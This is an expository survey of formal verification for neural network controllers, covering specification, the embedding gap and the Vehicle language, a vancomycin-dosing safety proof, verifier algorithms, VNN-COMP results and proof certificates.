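Faithfulness can never distinguish the robots. Error, robustness and the domain rule could with stricter numbers, but their definitions don't specify how strict those numbers should be. Tightening the robustness limit to 0.1 would reject the dangerous robot for the wrong reason. A robot that always drives at 9 metres per second also hits the wall, yet it is perfectly robust because its speed never changes. The limit v ≤ p needs no tuning because it comes from the equation for the robot's next distance. But like the original requirement, it accepts a robot that never moves.

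### Is a partial specification enough?

Some people doubt that a learned component can have a specification at all. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a long-standing consensus that people use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other. The argument is that if engineers could fully state what a network should do, they would program it instead of training it, so there is nothing to prove about a trained network.

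This argument is strong for perception. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. But they point out that engineers can specify precisely what the whole system must do. For example, an automatic emergency brake must keep the car more than some minimum distance Δ from every obstacle whenever the car is moving, and engineers can state this requirement without mentioning pixels.

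The argument also confuses a specification with an algorithm. The specification "the aircraft do not collide" is easy to write down but gives almost no help in choosing a turn. A specification can also be partial. Seshia and colleagues describe conditions of the form "P implies Q" as typically partial, since they restrict the outputs in some situations without determining the right output in every situation.

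Cordeiro and colleagues go further and argue that writing specifications is unavoidable, because robustness is a claim about inputs outside the training data and a network cannot learn it from the data alone. Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda (2022), in *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier*, also start from the difficulty of meeting requirements by learning from examples. They analyse a module that checks a network's outputs and changes any that break the rules, and prove that in common settings the module makes the usual error bounds no worse.

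ACAS Xu also poses a problem for the original argument because its intended function did exist, as a table. Engineers tried replacing the table with networks to save memory. But the table specifies the advice at only a finite number of points, and the networks also produce advice for every situation in between.

The reply seems right for safety, at least when people can describe the dangerous states by quantities such as distance and speed. It does not extend to performance, because a specification of good flying would have to balance safety against delay, fuel and needless turns in every possible encounter. In practice, engineers express that balance as a reward or cost function. Even if they prove that a controller avoids the dangerous states, they may have only average results as evidence that it performs well.

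### Which inputs are realistic?

All of these definitions except low error, which averages over D, require something to hold for every input in some set, and someone has to choose that set. Including every possible input is often too demanding. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and it doesn't matter how a car's vision network classifies static, so a proof attempt that fails on such an input doesn't reveal a fault that matters.

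Researchers would like to consider only the inputs that the network will receive in operation, called the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that nobody usually has a precise mathematical definition of it. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example, which can mean hundreds of millions of regions. These regions have the same gaps as the training data. Their size is also a guess. Large regions include meaningless inputs, while small ones leave out most real inputs.

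Seshia and colleagues suggest describing the scene and not the pixels. A scene s lists the cars, pedestrians and road conditions, and a procedure R renders it as an image R(s). Robustness then means that similar scenes give similar outputs:

s ≈ s′ implies f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)).

People can discuss and write down the range of scenes. But the renderer becomes part of the trusted base, because a proof about rendered images applies to a real camera only if the renderer and the camera produce similar pictures. Seshia and colleagues describe work on this idea as very preliminary.

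Controllers that read a few physical quantities are much easier to handle, because engineers can give a range for each quantity. Bak and Tran used the ranges from training, including 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft's own speed. The choice of ranges still matters a great deal. In the level-flight simulations that ended in near-collisions, the aircraft's own speed averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder's averaged 998. Verification cannot establish whether a drone is likely to meet such an intruder, because that depends on air traffic. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove safety for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a near-collision.

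We can define realistic inputs without guessing, as the states that the controller and plant can reach in closed loop from the permitted starting states. For example, the robot with w = 0.9 never reads 45 if it starts at exactly 50 metres. The set of realistic inputs depends on both the plant model and the controller, so it can change every time someone retrains the network.

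## How is a safety requirement translated into a question about the network?

The robot's rule v ≤ p compares a speed with a distance in metres, but engineers usually rescale measurements before a network receives them, as the satellite's software does, because networks learn best from small numbers on a common scale. Suppose the robot's designers convert distances between 0 and 100 metres with the formula

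x = (p − 50)/50.

The network then receives −1 at the wall, 0 at 50 metres and 1 at 100 metres. This conversion is called an embedding. A network verifier works only with the converted value x, so somebody has to restate the rule in terms of x before the verifier can check it.

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) call the lack of a practical method for translating a safety requirement into a question about the network the "embedding gap". Interactive theorem provers can reason about any conversion formula, but the restated requirement may involve hundreds of thousands of inputs, too many for a person to write out. Network verifiers can handle large networks, but not the arbitrary calculations that a conversion may contain. Engineers therefore tend to write the same requirement three times, for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and judge informally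 that the three versions agree.

### Three lemmas

Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof into three lemmas. Let f be the trained network, e the embedding, and u the function that converts the network's outputs back into meaningful quantities. The solution is u ∘ f ∘ e, which applies e, then f, then u. Let s(h) be the whole system with h as its controller. The labels below are added for convenience.

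- Network lemma: Ξ(f).
- Embedding lemma: for every g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
- System lemma: for every h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)).

In words, the trained network has property Ξ, any network with Ξ gives a solution with property Φ, and any solution with Φ makes the whole system satisfy Ψ. For the robot, the symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning for the robot |
|---|---|
| e | x = (p − 50)/50 |
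| f | The trained network N, which turns x into a speed |
| u | No change, because N already gives metres per second |
| s | The loop: read the distance, set the speed, move |
| Ψ | From any start between 0 and 100 metres, p never falls below 0 |
| Φ | 0 ≤ v ≤ p for every p in [0, 100] |
| Ξ | 0 ≤ N(x) ≤ 50x + 50 for every x in [−1, 1] |

Φ includes the condition v ≥ 0 because the rule now covers only the first 100 metres. A robot with a negative speed could back away beyond 100 metres, where nobody has checked the network.

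The system lemma takes one line. If p is between 0 and 100 and v is between 0 and p, the next distance p − v is also between 0 and 100, and the same argument applies at every later step. The embedding lemma is just as short. Any p in [0, 100] gives an x in [−1, 1], and Ξ then gives N(x) ≤ 50x + 50, which equals p. Only the network lemma depends on the trained weights. In terms of x, the safe robot's network is

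N(x) = 0.9·ReLU(50x + 50) − 0.9·ReLU(50x + 40),

and a network verifier has to show that this function has property Ξ. If someone retrains the network, only this lemma needs a new proof.

### Forgetting the conversion

Suppose an engineer forgets the embedding and gives the verifier the original rule, with x in place of p. The verifier then checks whether N(x) ≤ x for every x in [0, 100]. Since x = 0 means 50 metres and x = 100 means 5,050 metres, the property actually checked is

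v ≤ (p − 50)/50 for every p from 50 to 5,050 metres.

This property doesn't cover the last 50 metres before the wall. The safe robot fails the check because its speed at x = 0 is 9 and the rule allows only 0. The dangerous network N(x) = ReLU(−100x) passes because its output is 0 at 50 metres and beyond, so the robot stands still there. At 25 metres, however, x is −0.5 and the speed is 50, so the robot ends up 25 metres past the wall. The verifier's proof is valid, but the property it proves doesn't express the safety requirement.

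The same mistake can occur in the program that runs on the robot. If the proof uses the embedding but the program passes raw metres to the network, a robot 1 metre from the wall gives the network the input 1, which represents 100 metres in the embedding. The network sets a speed of 9 and the robot crashes, although Ξ is still true.

Both mistakes are harder to notice in a network with as many inputs as the satellite's, because the conversion needs much more algebra and the restated rule contains no quantities that an engineer would recognise and could check by eye.

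### From one specification to solver queries

Vehicle is a specification language with a compiler that does this algebra automatically. The user writes the requirement once, in ordinary units, and includes the embedding in the specification. In a simplified form of Vehicle's notation, the robot's specification would be:

```
@network   robot : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

normalise p = (p - 50) / 50

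@property
safe = forall p . 0 <= p <= 100 =>
         0 <= robot (normalise p) <= p
```

A tensor is an array of numbers with fixed dimensions. The first line declares that the network takes one real number and returns one. The user supplies the network's weights separately, as a file, when running the compiler. Vehicle's type system tracks dimensions, so the compiler rejects a specification that reads the sixth entry of a five-entry input.

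The compiler can turn the specification into a score for training the network, queries for a solver, or definitions for a theorem prover. Vehicle's published examples use Marabou as the solver. Marabou is a network verifier that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints, so the compiler has to describe a violation of the property as such a list. If Marabou establishes that no violation exists, the property holds.

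The main example in *Vehicle* is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. A network reads the current and previous measurements of the car's sideways position, a and b, and changes its sideways velocity by v. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and each measurement is within 0.25 metres of the truth. The proof of the system lemma needs the following property of the controller:

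if |a| ≤ 3.25 and |b| ≤ 3.25, then |v + 2a − b| < 1.25.

The limit of 3.25 is half the road's width plus the sensor error. The embedding sends each measurement m to (m + 4)/8, so the network receives x₀ = (a + 4)/8 and x₁ = (b + 4)/8. Substituting a = 8x₀ − 4 and b = 8x₁ − 4 gives

v + 2a − b = v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

A violation occurs when this value is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. The compiler produces one query for each case. Both restrict x₀ and x₁ to the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the remaining constraints are

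16x₀ − 8x₁ + v ≤ 2.75 in one query, and 16x₀ − 8x₁ + v ≥ 5.25 in the other.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues point out in the 2025 version of *Vehicle* that users normally never see these queries. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

For larger specifications, the compiler eliminates variables from systems of equations and inequalities using standard methods, and may produce many queries joined by "and" and "or". Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, calls this step surprisingly challenging, partly because compilation time should grow only in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs.

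Vehicle cannot make Marabou solve harder problems. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, which may multiply variables by constants but not by each other. The two-car rule p > v²/2B is not linear because it squares the input v. Vehicle also rejects statements that mix "for every" with "there exists", such as "for every position there is a wind speed at which the car turns left". In both cases the compiler reports which part of the specification caused the problem, which is useful because some specifications are more than 300 lines long.

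### VNN-LIB and CAISAR

VNN-LIB is a standard format for queries about neural networks, so a specification language doesn't need a separate translation for each solver. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) extends it to cover several networks in one query, networks with several inputs or outputs, and the values in hidden layers. With several networks in a query, an engineer can ask whether a retrained controller ever drives faster than the old one at the same distance.

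The new version also has a type system and a formal semantics, so two solvers should agree on what a query means. The semantics takes as an input a definition of what the networks compute, called a network theory. This gives VNN-LIB a precise meaning even though ONNX has no formal semantics. But two solvers could still disagree about the same query if they interpret an ONNX operation differently.

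A VNN-LIB query also doesn't record what its numbers stand for, so a higher-level language has to link them to physical units such as metres. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) describes a method for translating a specification in real-world units, including its normalisation, into VNN-LIB 2.0. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues note that existing solvers for non-linear constraints do not yet work with version 2.0, so Vehicle cannot use them.

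CAISAR, built with the program-verification tool Why3, is another high-level specification language for networks. It translates a specification for a range of solvers, so an engineer can check the same property with several of them. According to Daggitt and colleagues, who developed Vehicle and so have an interest in the comparison, CAISAR does not address the embedding gap or connect specifications to training, and it cannot export results to an interactive theorem prover. If they are right, CAISAR could help prove the robot's network lemma, but the engineer would need other tools to show what the lemma implies about the robot and the wall.

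### Exporting the result to a theorem prover

The solver's answer is useful only if the theorem prover can combine it with the proof about the plant. Vehicle originally exported specifications only to Agda. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) added exports to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, an industrial prover that banks use to verify financial software, and described the work in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. They proved the car's safety in all four provers.

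The network appears in the theorem prover only as an unknown function with a stated property. Representing the trained network itself in a prover is difficult because PyTorch, a common training library, has about 3,500 operations. Earlier attempts supported only three and ran into problems with size.

| Prover | Numbers | How the network's property enters | Linked to Vehicle's stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
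| Agda | Fractions | Agda asks Vehicle to confirm the result | Yes |
| Rocq | Real numbers | Axiom | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | Real numbers | Named assumption | No |
| Imandra | Real numbers | Axiom | No |

The last column matters when someone retrains a network. Vehicle stores each solver result with a hash, a short code calculated from the network file. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails. Checking the hash avoids rerunning the solver, which would be too slow because Agda may recheck a proof several times a minute.

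Theorem provers distinguish between a test that a program can run, such as whether x ≤ 0, and a claim that needs a proof, such as a statement about every x. Vehicle lets users write both in the same way, because many machine-learning engineers are unfamiliar with the distinction. When it exports a specification, its compiler infers the right form from the context. If the specification uses the same "not" function in a test and in a claim, the compiler creates a version for each.

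### Is the translation itself proved correct?

Daggitt and colleagues report an Agda proof that Vehicle's translation into solver queries is sound. The proof also covers the translation into training scores and shows that the two translations agree about the property. It assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their results. The proof covers the translation method but not the compiler that people run, which is a separate program written in Haskell, so a programming error in the compiler could still produce a wrong query.

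Vehicle's export to theorem provers has weaker support. In 2025 its developers had no formal proof that the export was correct. The 2026 paper gives a pen-and-paper proof for the step into an intermediate language shared by all four provers. That proof assumes that Vehicle's type checker and related components work correctly, and it doesn't cover the final step, in which the compiler writes the Rocq, Agda, Isabelle or Imandra file. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Vehicle part of the trusted base, but they consider the risk low because Vehicle's language is much simpler than a prover's logic.

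The printed examples suggest how the final step could go wrong. The Agda file for the car normalises a measurement as (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file appears to have x + 4/8, which adds a half instead of rescaling. This may be only a slip in the printed listing. If the compiler produced it, the Rocq axiom would describe the network's behaviour on different inputs from those that Marabou checked, and no existing proof about Vehicle would rule out such an error.

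### A drug-dosing controller

The most complete use of these methods so far is on a controller that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that the controller never causes an overdose, however long treatment lasts. They use Vehicle for every step from specification to system proof.

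They use a simple model that treats the body as a single container. After a dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

Here kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. The concentration rises, peaks at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and then falls. For repeated doses, the model starts a new curve at each dose and adds the curves. This sum is exact because elimination in this model is proportional to concentration, although Sirman and colleagues describe it as an overestimate.

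The safety requirement is that the total never exceeds a limit, C_safe. To find a suitable condition on the network, they consider the moment when it chooses a dose. If the current concentration is c, the new dose must not add more than C_safe − c, even at its peak. With f(c) as the chosen dose, this gives the condition ψ:

c + C(f(c), t*) ≤ C_safe, for every c from 0 to C_safe.

The file that Vehicle exported for the study has kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and C_safe = 30, without units. With these values, a dose peaks after about 0.25 time units and adds about 0.0415 for each unit of the drug, so ψ becomes

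c + 0.0415·f(c) ≤ 30.

The controller may give up to about 241 units at a concentration of 20, but must give none at 30. The exponentials in the original formula are now constants, so the condition is linear and Marabou can check it.

The network takes the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs and has one output, the dose. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units. It learned to imitate a simple dosing rule from simulations of 50 patients over 24 days, in which the rule chose a dose every 12 hours.

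Marabou checked ψ for every combination of inputs in the permitted ranges, including temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and ages from 18 to 89. The proof therefore still holds if the patient's temperature changes within that range during treatment, but it does not cover a fever of 40.5 °C.

### The induction in Rocq

The Rocq proof shows that any controller that satisfies ψ keeps the total within the limit. The proof also assumes that doses are never negative and that the interval between doses is at least t*. In the example, the interval is 2 and t* is about 0.25, so every dose is past its peak when the next one arrives.

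The proof is by induction on the number of doses. For a single dose, ψ limits the peak to C_safe. Now suppose the total concentration has stayed within that limit and the controller is about to give another dose. Let c′ be the concentration at that moment. The contribution from earlier doses can only fall from then on, so it never exceeds c′. The new dose adds at most its peak, C(f(c′), t*). By ψ, c′ plus that peak is at most C_safe, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose.

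This argument takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq, much of it about derivatives and continuity. Daggitt and colleagues, who also describe the study in a 2026 paper, believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a network controlling a continuous physical process stays safe for unlimited time. The Rocq proof covers all positive values of kₐ, kₑ and V, as long as kₐ and kₑ differ. The solver result covers only one set of values at a time, so the network has to be checked again for a patient who absorbs the drug at a different rate.

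### Checking the details

Vehicle cannot represent the exact exponentials in ψ, so Sirman and colleagues replaced each with an upper and a lower bound and verified the bounds in Rocq. The right choice of bounds depends on whether kₐ or kₑ is larger, and the paper's main text swaps the two cases. It says that when kₑ < kₐ, the factor containing kₐ − kₑ and the difference between the exponentials are both negative, but they are both positive.

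The specification in the appendix handles the cases correctly. With the example values, it uses the upper bound for e^(−kₑt*) and the lower bound for e^(−kₐt*), which makes the estimated peak slightly too high, as safety requires. The version in the main text would make the estimate slightly too low and permit a first dose that peaks at about 30.04 instead of 30.

The printed theorem also appears to limit only the drug that the controller adds, without counting any already in the patient's blood when treatment starts. That initial concentration, c, can be as high as C_safe. In the printed definitions, the controller uses c to choose the first dose, but the total includes only the doses the controller gives. This gap doesn't affect a patient who starts with none of the drug.

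For other patients, the gap looks repairable. The amount of the original drug can only decline, and ψ already allows for that drug when the controller chooses the first dose. Adding a declining term for it to both the total and the concentration that the controller reads should make the same induction work.

To prove that a total is at most 30, a solver looks for a case where it exceeds 30. Marabou cannot handle "exceeds", so Vehicle replaced it with "is at least". Sirman and colleagues call this change unsound. As they describe it, the change should not let an unsafe network pass, because if no total reaches 30 then none exceeds it. But it produces false alarms when a value is exactly at the limit. The safe robot would trigger one at the wall, where its speed and distance are both zero.

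They rewrote the specification with strict inequalities, so that every total had to be below 30 and every dose above 0. These requirements conflict when the concentration is already 30, because any positive dose takes the total over the limit. They therefore split the range at 29.7, which is 99 per cent of the limit. Up to 29.7, the predicted total must stay below 30. From 29.7 to 30, the dose must be less than 0.001, and they count any dose that small as zero. A Rocq proof shows that the rewritten conditions imply the original one. The result applies exactly only if the device that delivers the drug also treats such doses as zero.

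Vehicle's type checker would accept the dosing specification even if it left out the normalisation. The specification has one type for normalised inputs and another for unnormalised inputs, but both are lists of five real numbers. Several of its conditions use the name of the normalised type for values in ordinary clinical units, and the compiler accepts this. It does no harm here because the specification normalises the values before they reach the network.

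Rocq accepts Marabou's results as axioms, without proof. If Marabou or Vehicle made a mistake, the general theorem about controllers that satisfy ψ would still be true, but it might not apply to this network. Sirman and colleagues hope to replace the axioms with certificates that a theorem prover can check.

They also did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, because they aimed to show that a network could meet the safety condition. A network that always output a dose of 0.0005 would pass every check, just as a robot that never moves satisfies v ≤ p.

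## How is a network's behaviour proved, and who checks the proof?

The safety proof for the vancomycin controller depends on a result from Marabou that Rocq accepted without proof. Marabou is one of more than a dozen network verifiers. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, these verifiers typically check properties of the form already used for ACAS Xu: P(x) implies Q(f(x)), for every input x. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but gives an output that breaks Q. It either finds one, establishes that none exists, or stops without an answer. For the robot with w = 0.9, P is 0 ≤ p ≤ 100. The rule v ≤ p compares an output with an input, so it helps to add a connection that carries p to the output layer. The network then computes p − v, the robot's next distance, and Q becomes p − v ≥ 0.

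### Why the problem is hard

In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. It is therefore as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every one of a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". Nobody knows a method that solves every large 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

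A ReLU network can encode such a puzzle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks that do so with a single hidden layer. One way to build them is to give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The condition "A or not B or C" becomes the unit

ReLU(B − A − C).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit gives 1 if the condition fails (A and C false, B true) and 0 otherwise. To rule out values such as 0.5, the network also computes

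ReLU(A) − 2·ReLU(A − 0.5)

for each variable. This expression rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, so it is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes all these expressions zero at once. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly too.

This result concerns the worst case. Trained networks are often easier to verify, because many units stay on or stay off for every input in a limited range.

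### Three attempts at the robot

The simplest way to cover infinitely many inputs is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. Take distances from 0 to 10 metres. ReLU(p) lies between 0 and 10, and the second unit gives 0, so v lies between 0 and 9. Subtracting the ranges gives

−9 ≤ p − v ≤ 10,

which proves nothing. The −9 comes from pairing a distance of 0 with a speed of 9, although the robot reaches that speed only at 10 metres. Cutting the range into smaller pieces helps further out but never finishes the job. On a piece from 0 to d, the lower bound is −0.9d, which is negative however small d is.

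Tracking how v depends on p solves this problem. In this range v = 0.9p, so p − v = 0.1p, which is never negative.

Over the whole range from 0 to 100 metres, the second unit is off for some distances and on for others. Its input, z = p − 10, runs from −10 to 90. A verifier can enclose the bent graph of ReLU between two straight lines:

s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.9(z + 10), where s can be any slope from 0 to 1.

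The next distance is p − v = 0.1p + 0.9·ReLU(p − 10), so replacing ReLU with the lower line gives a lower bound on that distance. With s = 1, the bound is p − 9, which is −9 at the wall, even though the line coincides with ReLU from 0 to 90.

Splitting the range at p = 10 solves this, because it gives the same two cases as the earlier proof by hand, 0.1p and p − 9. Setting s = 0 instead gives the bound 0.1p over the whole range without a split. The upper line gives v ≥ 0.9p − 0.81p = 0.09p, which proves the other half of the requirement, that the robot never backs away.

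### Bounds and splits on larger networks

The same method works for networks with many layers. Singh, Sarita and colleagues explain it using DeepPoly, a widely used verification method, in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025). DeepPoly starts from an expression for the output and replaces each unit with one of its bounding lines. To find a lower bound, it uses the lower line where the unit has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. It repeats this backwards through the layers until only the network's inputs remain in the expression.

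The result is a linear bound, F(x) ≥ a·x + b, for every x in a box (a range for each input). The smallest value of a·x + b in the box is easy to calculate, because it occurs when inputs with positive coefficients are at their lowest and inputs with negative coefficients are at their highest. If that value is greater than zero, F is positive throughout the box.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed mainly at the University of Illinois, combines such bounds with branch and bound. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the problem and tries each part again. Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. The α in its name refers to the adjustable slopes, like s above, which it tunes to raise the lower bound. The β refers to a technique for including the conditions that a split adds, such as "this unit is on", in the bounds. The program also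 handles curves such as tanh, the function in the drone's fastest network.

It can split an input's range into smaller ranges, or split a unit into its on and off cases. Splitting input ranges suits a network with few inputs, such as the robot's. The satellite's network has 39 inputs, and halving the range of each just once would produce about 550 billion boxes.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier in the 2026 competition, suggests how much splitting matters. SuperSimple uses the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN, including tuned slopes, but never splits. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

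### Solving constraints

Marabou approaches the problem as a system of constraints. It introduces an unknown for every intermediate value in the network. Each weighted sum is a linear equation, and each ReLU unit offers two cases:

- on: the output equals the input, and the input is at least 0;
- off: the output is 0, and the input is at most 0.

Once every unit is assigned a case, the system is linear, and standard methods can decide whether it has a solution. Marabou avoids trying every combination of cases by computing tighter ranges for the unknowns, which often determine a unit's case without a split. For the robot, p ≥ 0 means the first unit can stay in its "on" case, so only the second has to be split into two cases. The verifier adds the constraint v > p, which describes a violation, and finds no solution in either case.

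Modern verifiers use ideas from both approaches. NeuralSAT, for example, calculates bounds and searches through the cases as modern logic solvers do, learning from each failed combination.

### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020, and its organisers now run all the verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and again in 2026. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, each pairing a network with a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The following results come from Ladner and colleagues.

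| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a stability function | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

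The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network in the table, but some of the properties in those instances allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves few units undecided. The transformers are nearly two thousand times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN solved fewer than two thirds of their instances.

The percentages also depend on how people chose the instances. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of these benchmarks. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, it removed properties that a basic method could prove. A less selective test used six image classifiers trained to be robust, with 10,000 properties each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 per cent of properties overall and 14 per cent for the hardest network.

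ACAS Xu verification has become much faster since 2017, when the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. One of them, PyRAT, took one to three seconds on each of the first 46 instances, excluding start-up time.

The drone's and the satellite's networks have fewer hidden units than an ACAS Xu network, so their size should not be an obstacle. Their smooth functions and the satellite's 39 inputs could still make them harder to verify.

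### When verifiers are wrong

A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Eight of the 13 verifiers lost points this way in 2026. Agate had 955 penalties, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, 86 of them on networks that classify sentences. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where standard searches rarely find them. These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false claims of proof, so verifiers declared unsafe networks safe fewer times than the totals show.

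Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, and the organisers do this, although rounding complicates cases very close to the limit. They have no such check for a claim that no counterexample exists, and can reject it only if somebody else finds a counterexample.

On the transformer benchmark, a verifier called Act claimed to have proved all 200 properties and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases where they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose a faulty verifier. Act may have a better method for transformers, or some of its 77 extra answers may be wrong, and the competition results don't show which.

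Verifiers can give wrong answers because of bugs and numerical errors, which an attacker could exploit. Komendantskaya notes that a mature verifier is a complex library for several platforms, and that proving it correct directly would be close to infeasible.

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, raises the same problem in a new form, because its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 instances with no recorded errors, which is impressive evidence that it works correctly but does not prove that it does.

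### Farkas certificates

Translation validation checks each of a compiler's outputs instead of proving the compiler correct. Verifiers can similarly produce a certificate with each answer, so that the answer can be checked. For constraint solvers, the certificate relies on Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some non-negative multiples of the inequalities add up to an obvious contradiction.

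Suppose a violation means that the robot overshoots by at least a centimetre, so v − p ≥ 0.01. When the second unit is off, the constraints include

p ≥ 0  
0.9p − v ≥ 0  
v − p ≥ 0.01.

Multiplying the top line by 0.1 and adding the other two lines to it cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 ≥ 0.01. This is false, so no distance and speed satisfy all three constraints.

When the second unit is on, the distance is at least 10 and the speed is 9:

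p ≥ 10  
9 − v ≥ 0  
v − p ≥ 0.01.

Adding these lines gives 9 ≥ 10.01, which is also false.

The certificate is the split at the second unit, with multipliers 0.1, 1 and 1 for the "off" case and 1, 1 and 1 for the "on" case. A checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or whether the verifier has bugs. For the unsafe robot, with w = 1.1, no multipliers work in the "off" case, because p = 1 and v = 1.1 satisfy all its constraints.

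### A checker with its own proof

Isac and colleagues extended Marabou in 2022 to produce proof certificates. Each certificate is a tree that records how Marabou split the problem, with multipliers that show a contradiction at the end of every branch. They wrote the certificate checker in C++, and Komendantskaya points out that the checker itself then had to be trusted. It had not been proved correct, and its floating-point arithmetic could introduce errors.

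Desmartin and colleagues then built a checker in Imandra, the industrial theorem prover that Vehicle can also export to. Imandra can run a program and prove theorems about it in the same language, so the checker that people run is the same one the proof covers. It also uses exact arithmetic, so the check has no rounding errors. According to Komendantskaya, this was the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

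The extra assurance takes more time and storage. Exact fractions can grow to many digits, so computing with them is slower than with the floating-point numbers that processors handle directly. The certificate also grows with the search, because every branch needs its own multipliers. A counterexample is a single input, but if a verifier splits a problem into 50,000 parts, the certificate must justify 50,000 contradictions.

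Another limitation is that the checker confirms only that a list of constraints has no solution, not that the list describes the network correctly. If Marabou misread the network's ONNX file when it wrote the list, the certificate could be valid for a different network. Such an error is a real possibility because ONNX does not fully define what its operations compute.

Farkas' lemma applies to linear constraints, so it can handle a ReLU unit, which is linear in each of its two cases. A tanh unit is a smooth curve with no linear section, so it has to be bounded by straight lines. A certificate for the drone's fastest network would therefore also have to prove that each line stays on one side of the curve.

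Certificates are not yet part of the competition. Marabou was not among the 13 verifiers in 2026, so the results don't show how fast a verifier that produces certificates would be compared with the leaders. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal. NeuralSAT's developers have published their own method for generating and checking proofs, and TorchLean can check certificates inside Lean.

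### From one neuron to a whole layer

Another way to reduce the need for trust is to generate the verifier's code from a definition that people can reason about. Researchers usually define a method such as DeepPoly one neuron at a time and prove it sound in that form, meaning that the calculated bounds always contain the true values. But a program that processed neurons one by one would be far too slow, so programmers rewrite the method to handle whole layers as tensors.

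This rewriting can introduce errors without any warning. Suppose a program must multiply the list (1, 10) by a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). It could match the list to the columns, which gives (1, 20) and (3, 40), or to the rows, which gives (1, 2) and (30, 40). Singh and colleagues point out that both versions run normally, but only one has the intended meaning. Common tensor libraries choose between them by a fixed rule, regardless of the definition. In a verifier, the wrong choice could combine a weight with the bounds of the wrong neuron and produce a false proof.

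Singh and colleagues' system, Neuton, automatically rewrites neuron-level definitions as tensor code. The user writes the definition in a language called ConstraintFlow, in which DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. Neuton records what each dimension of each tensor stands for and uses this to insert the operations missing from the definition. Singh and colleagues prove that the resulting code has the same meaning as the neuron-level definition.

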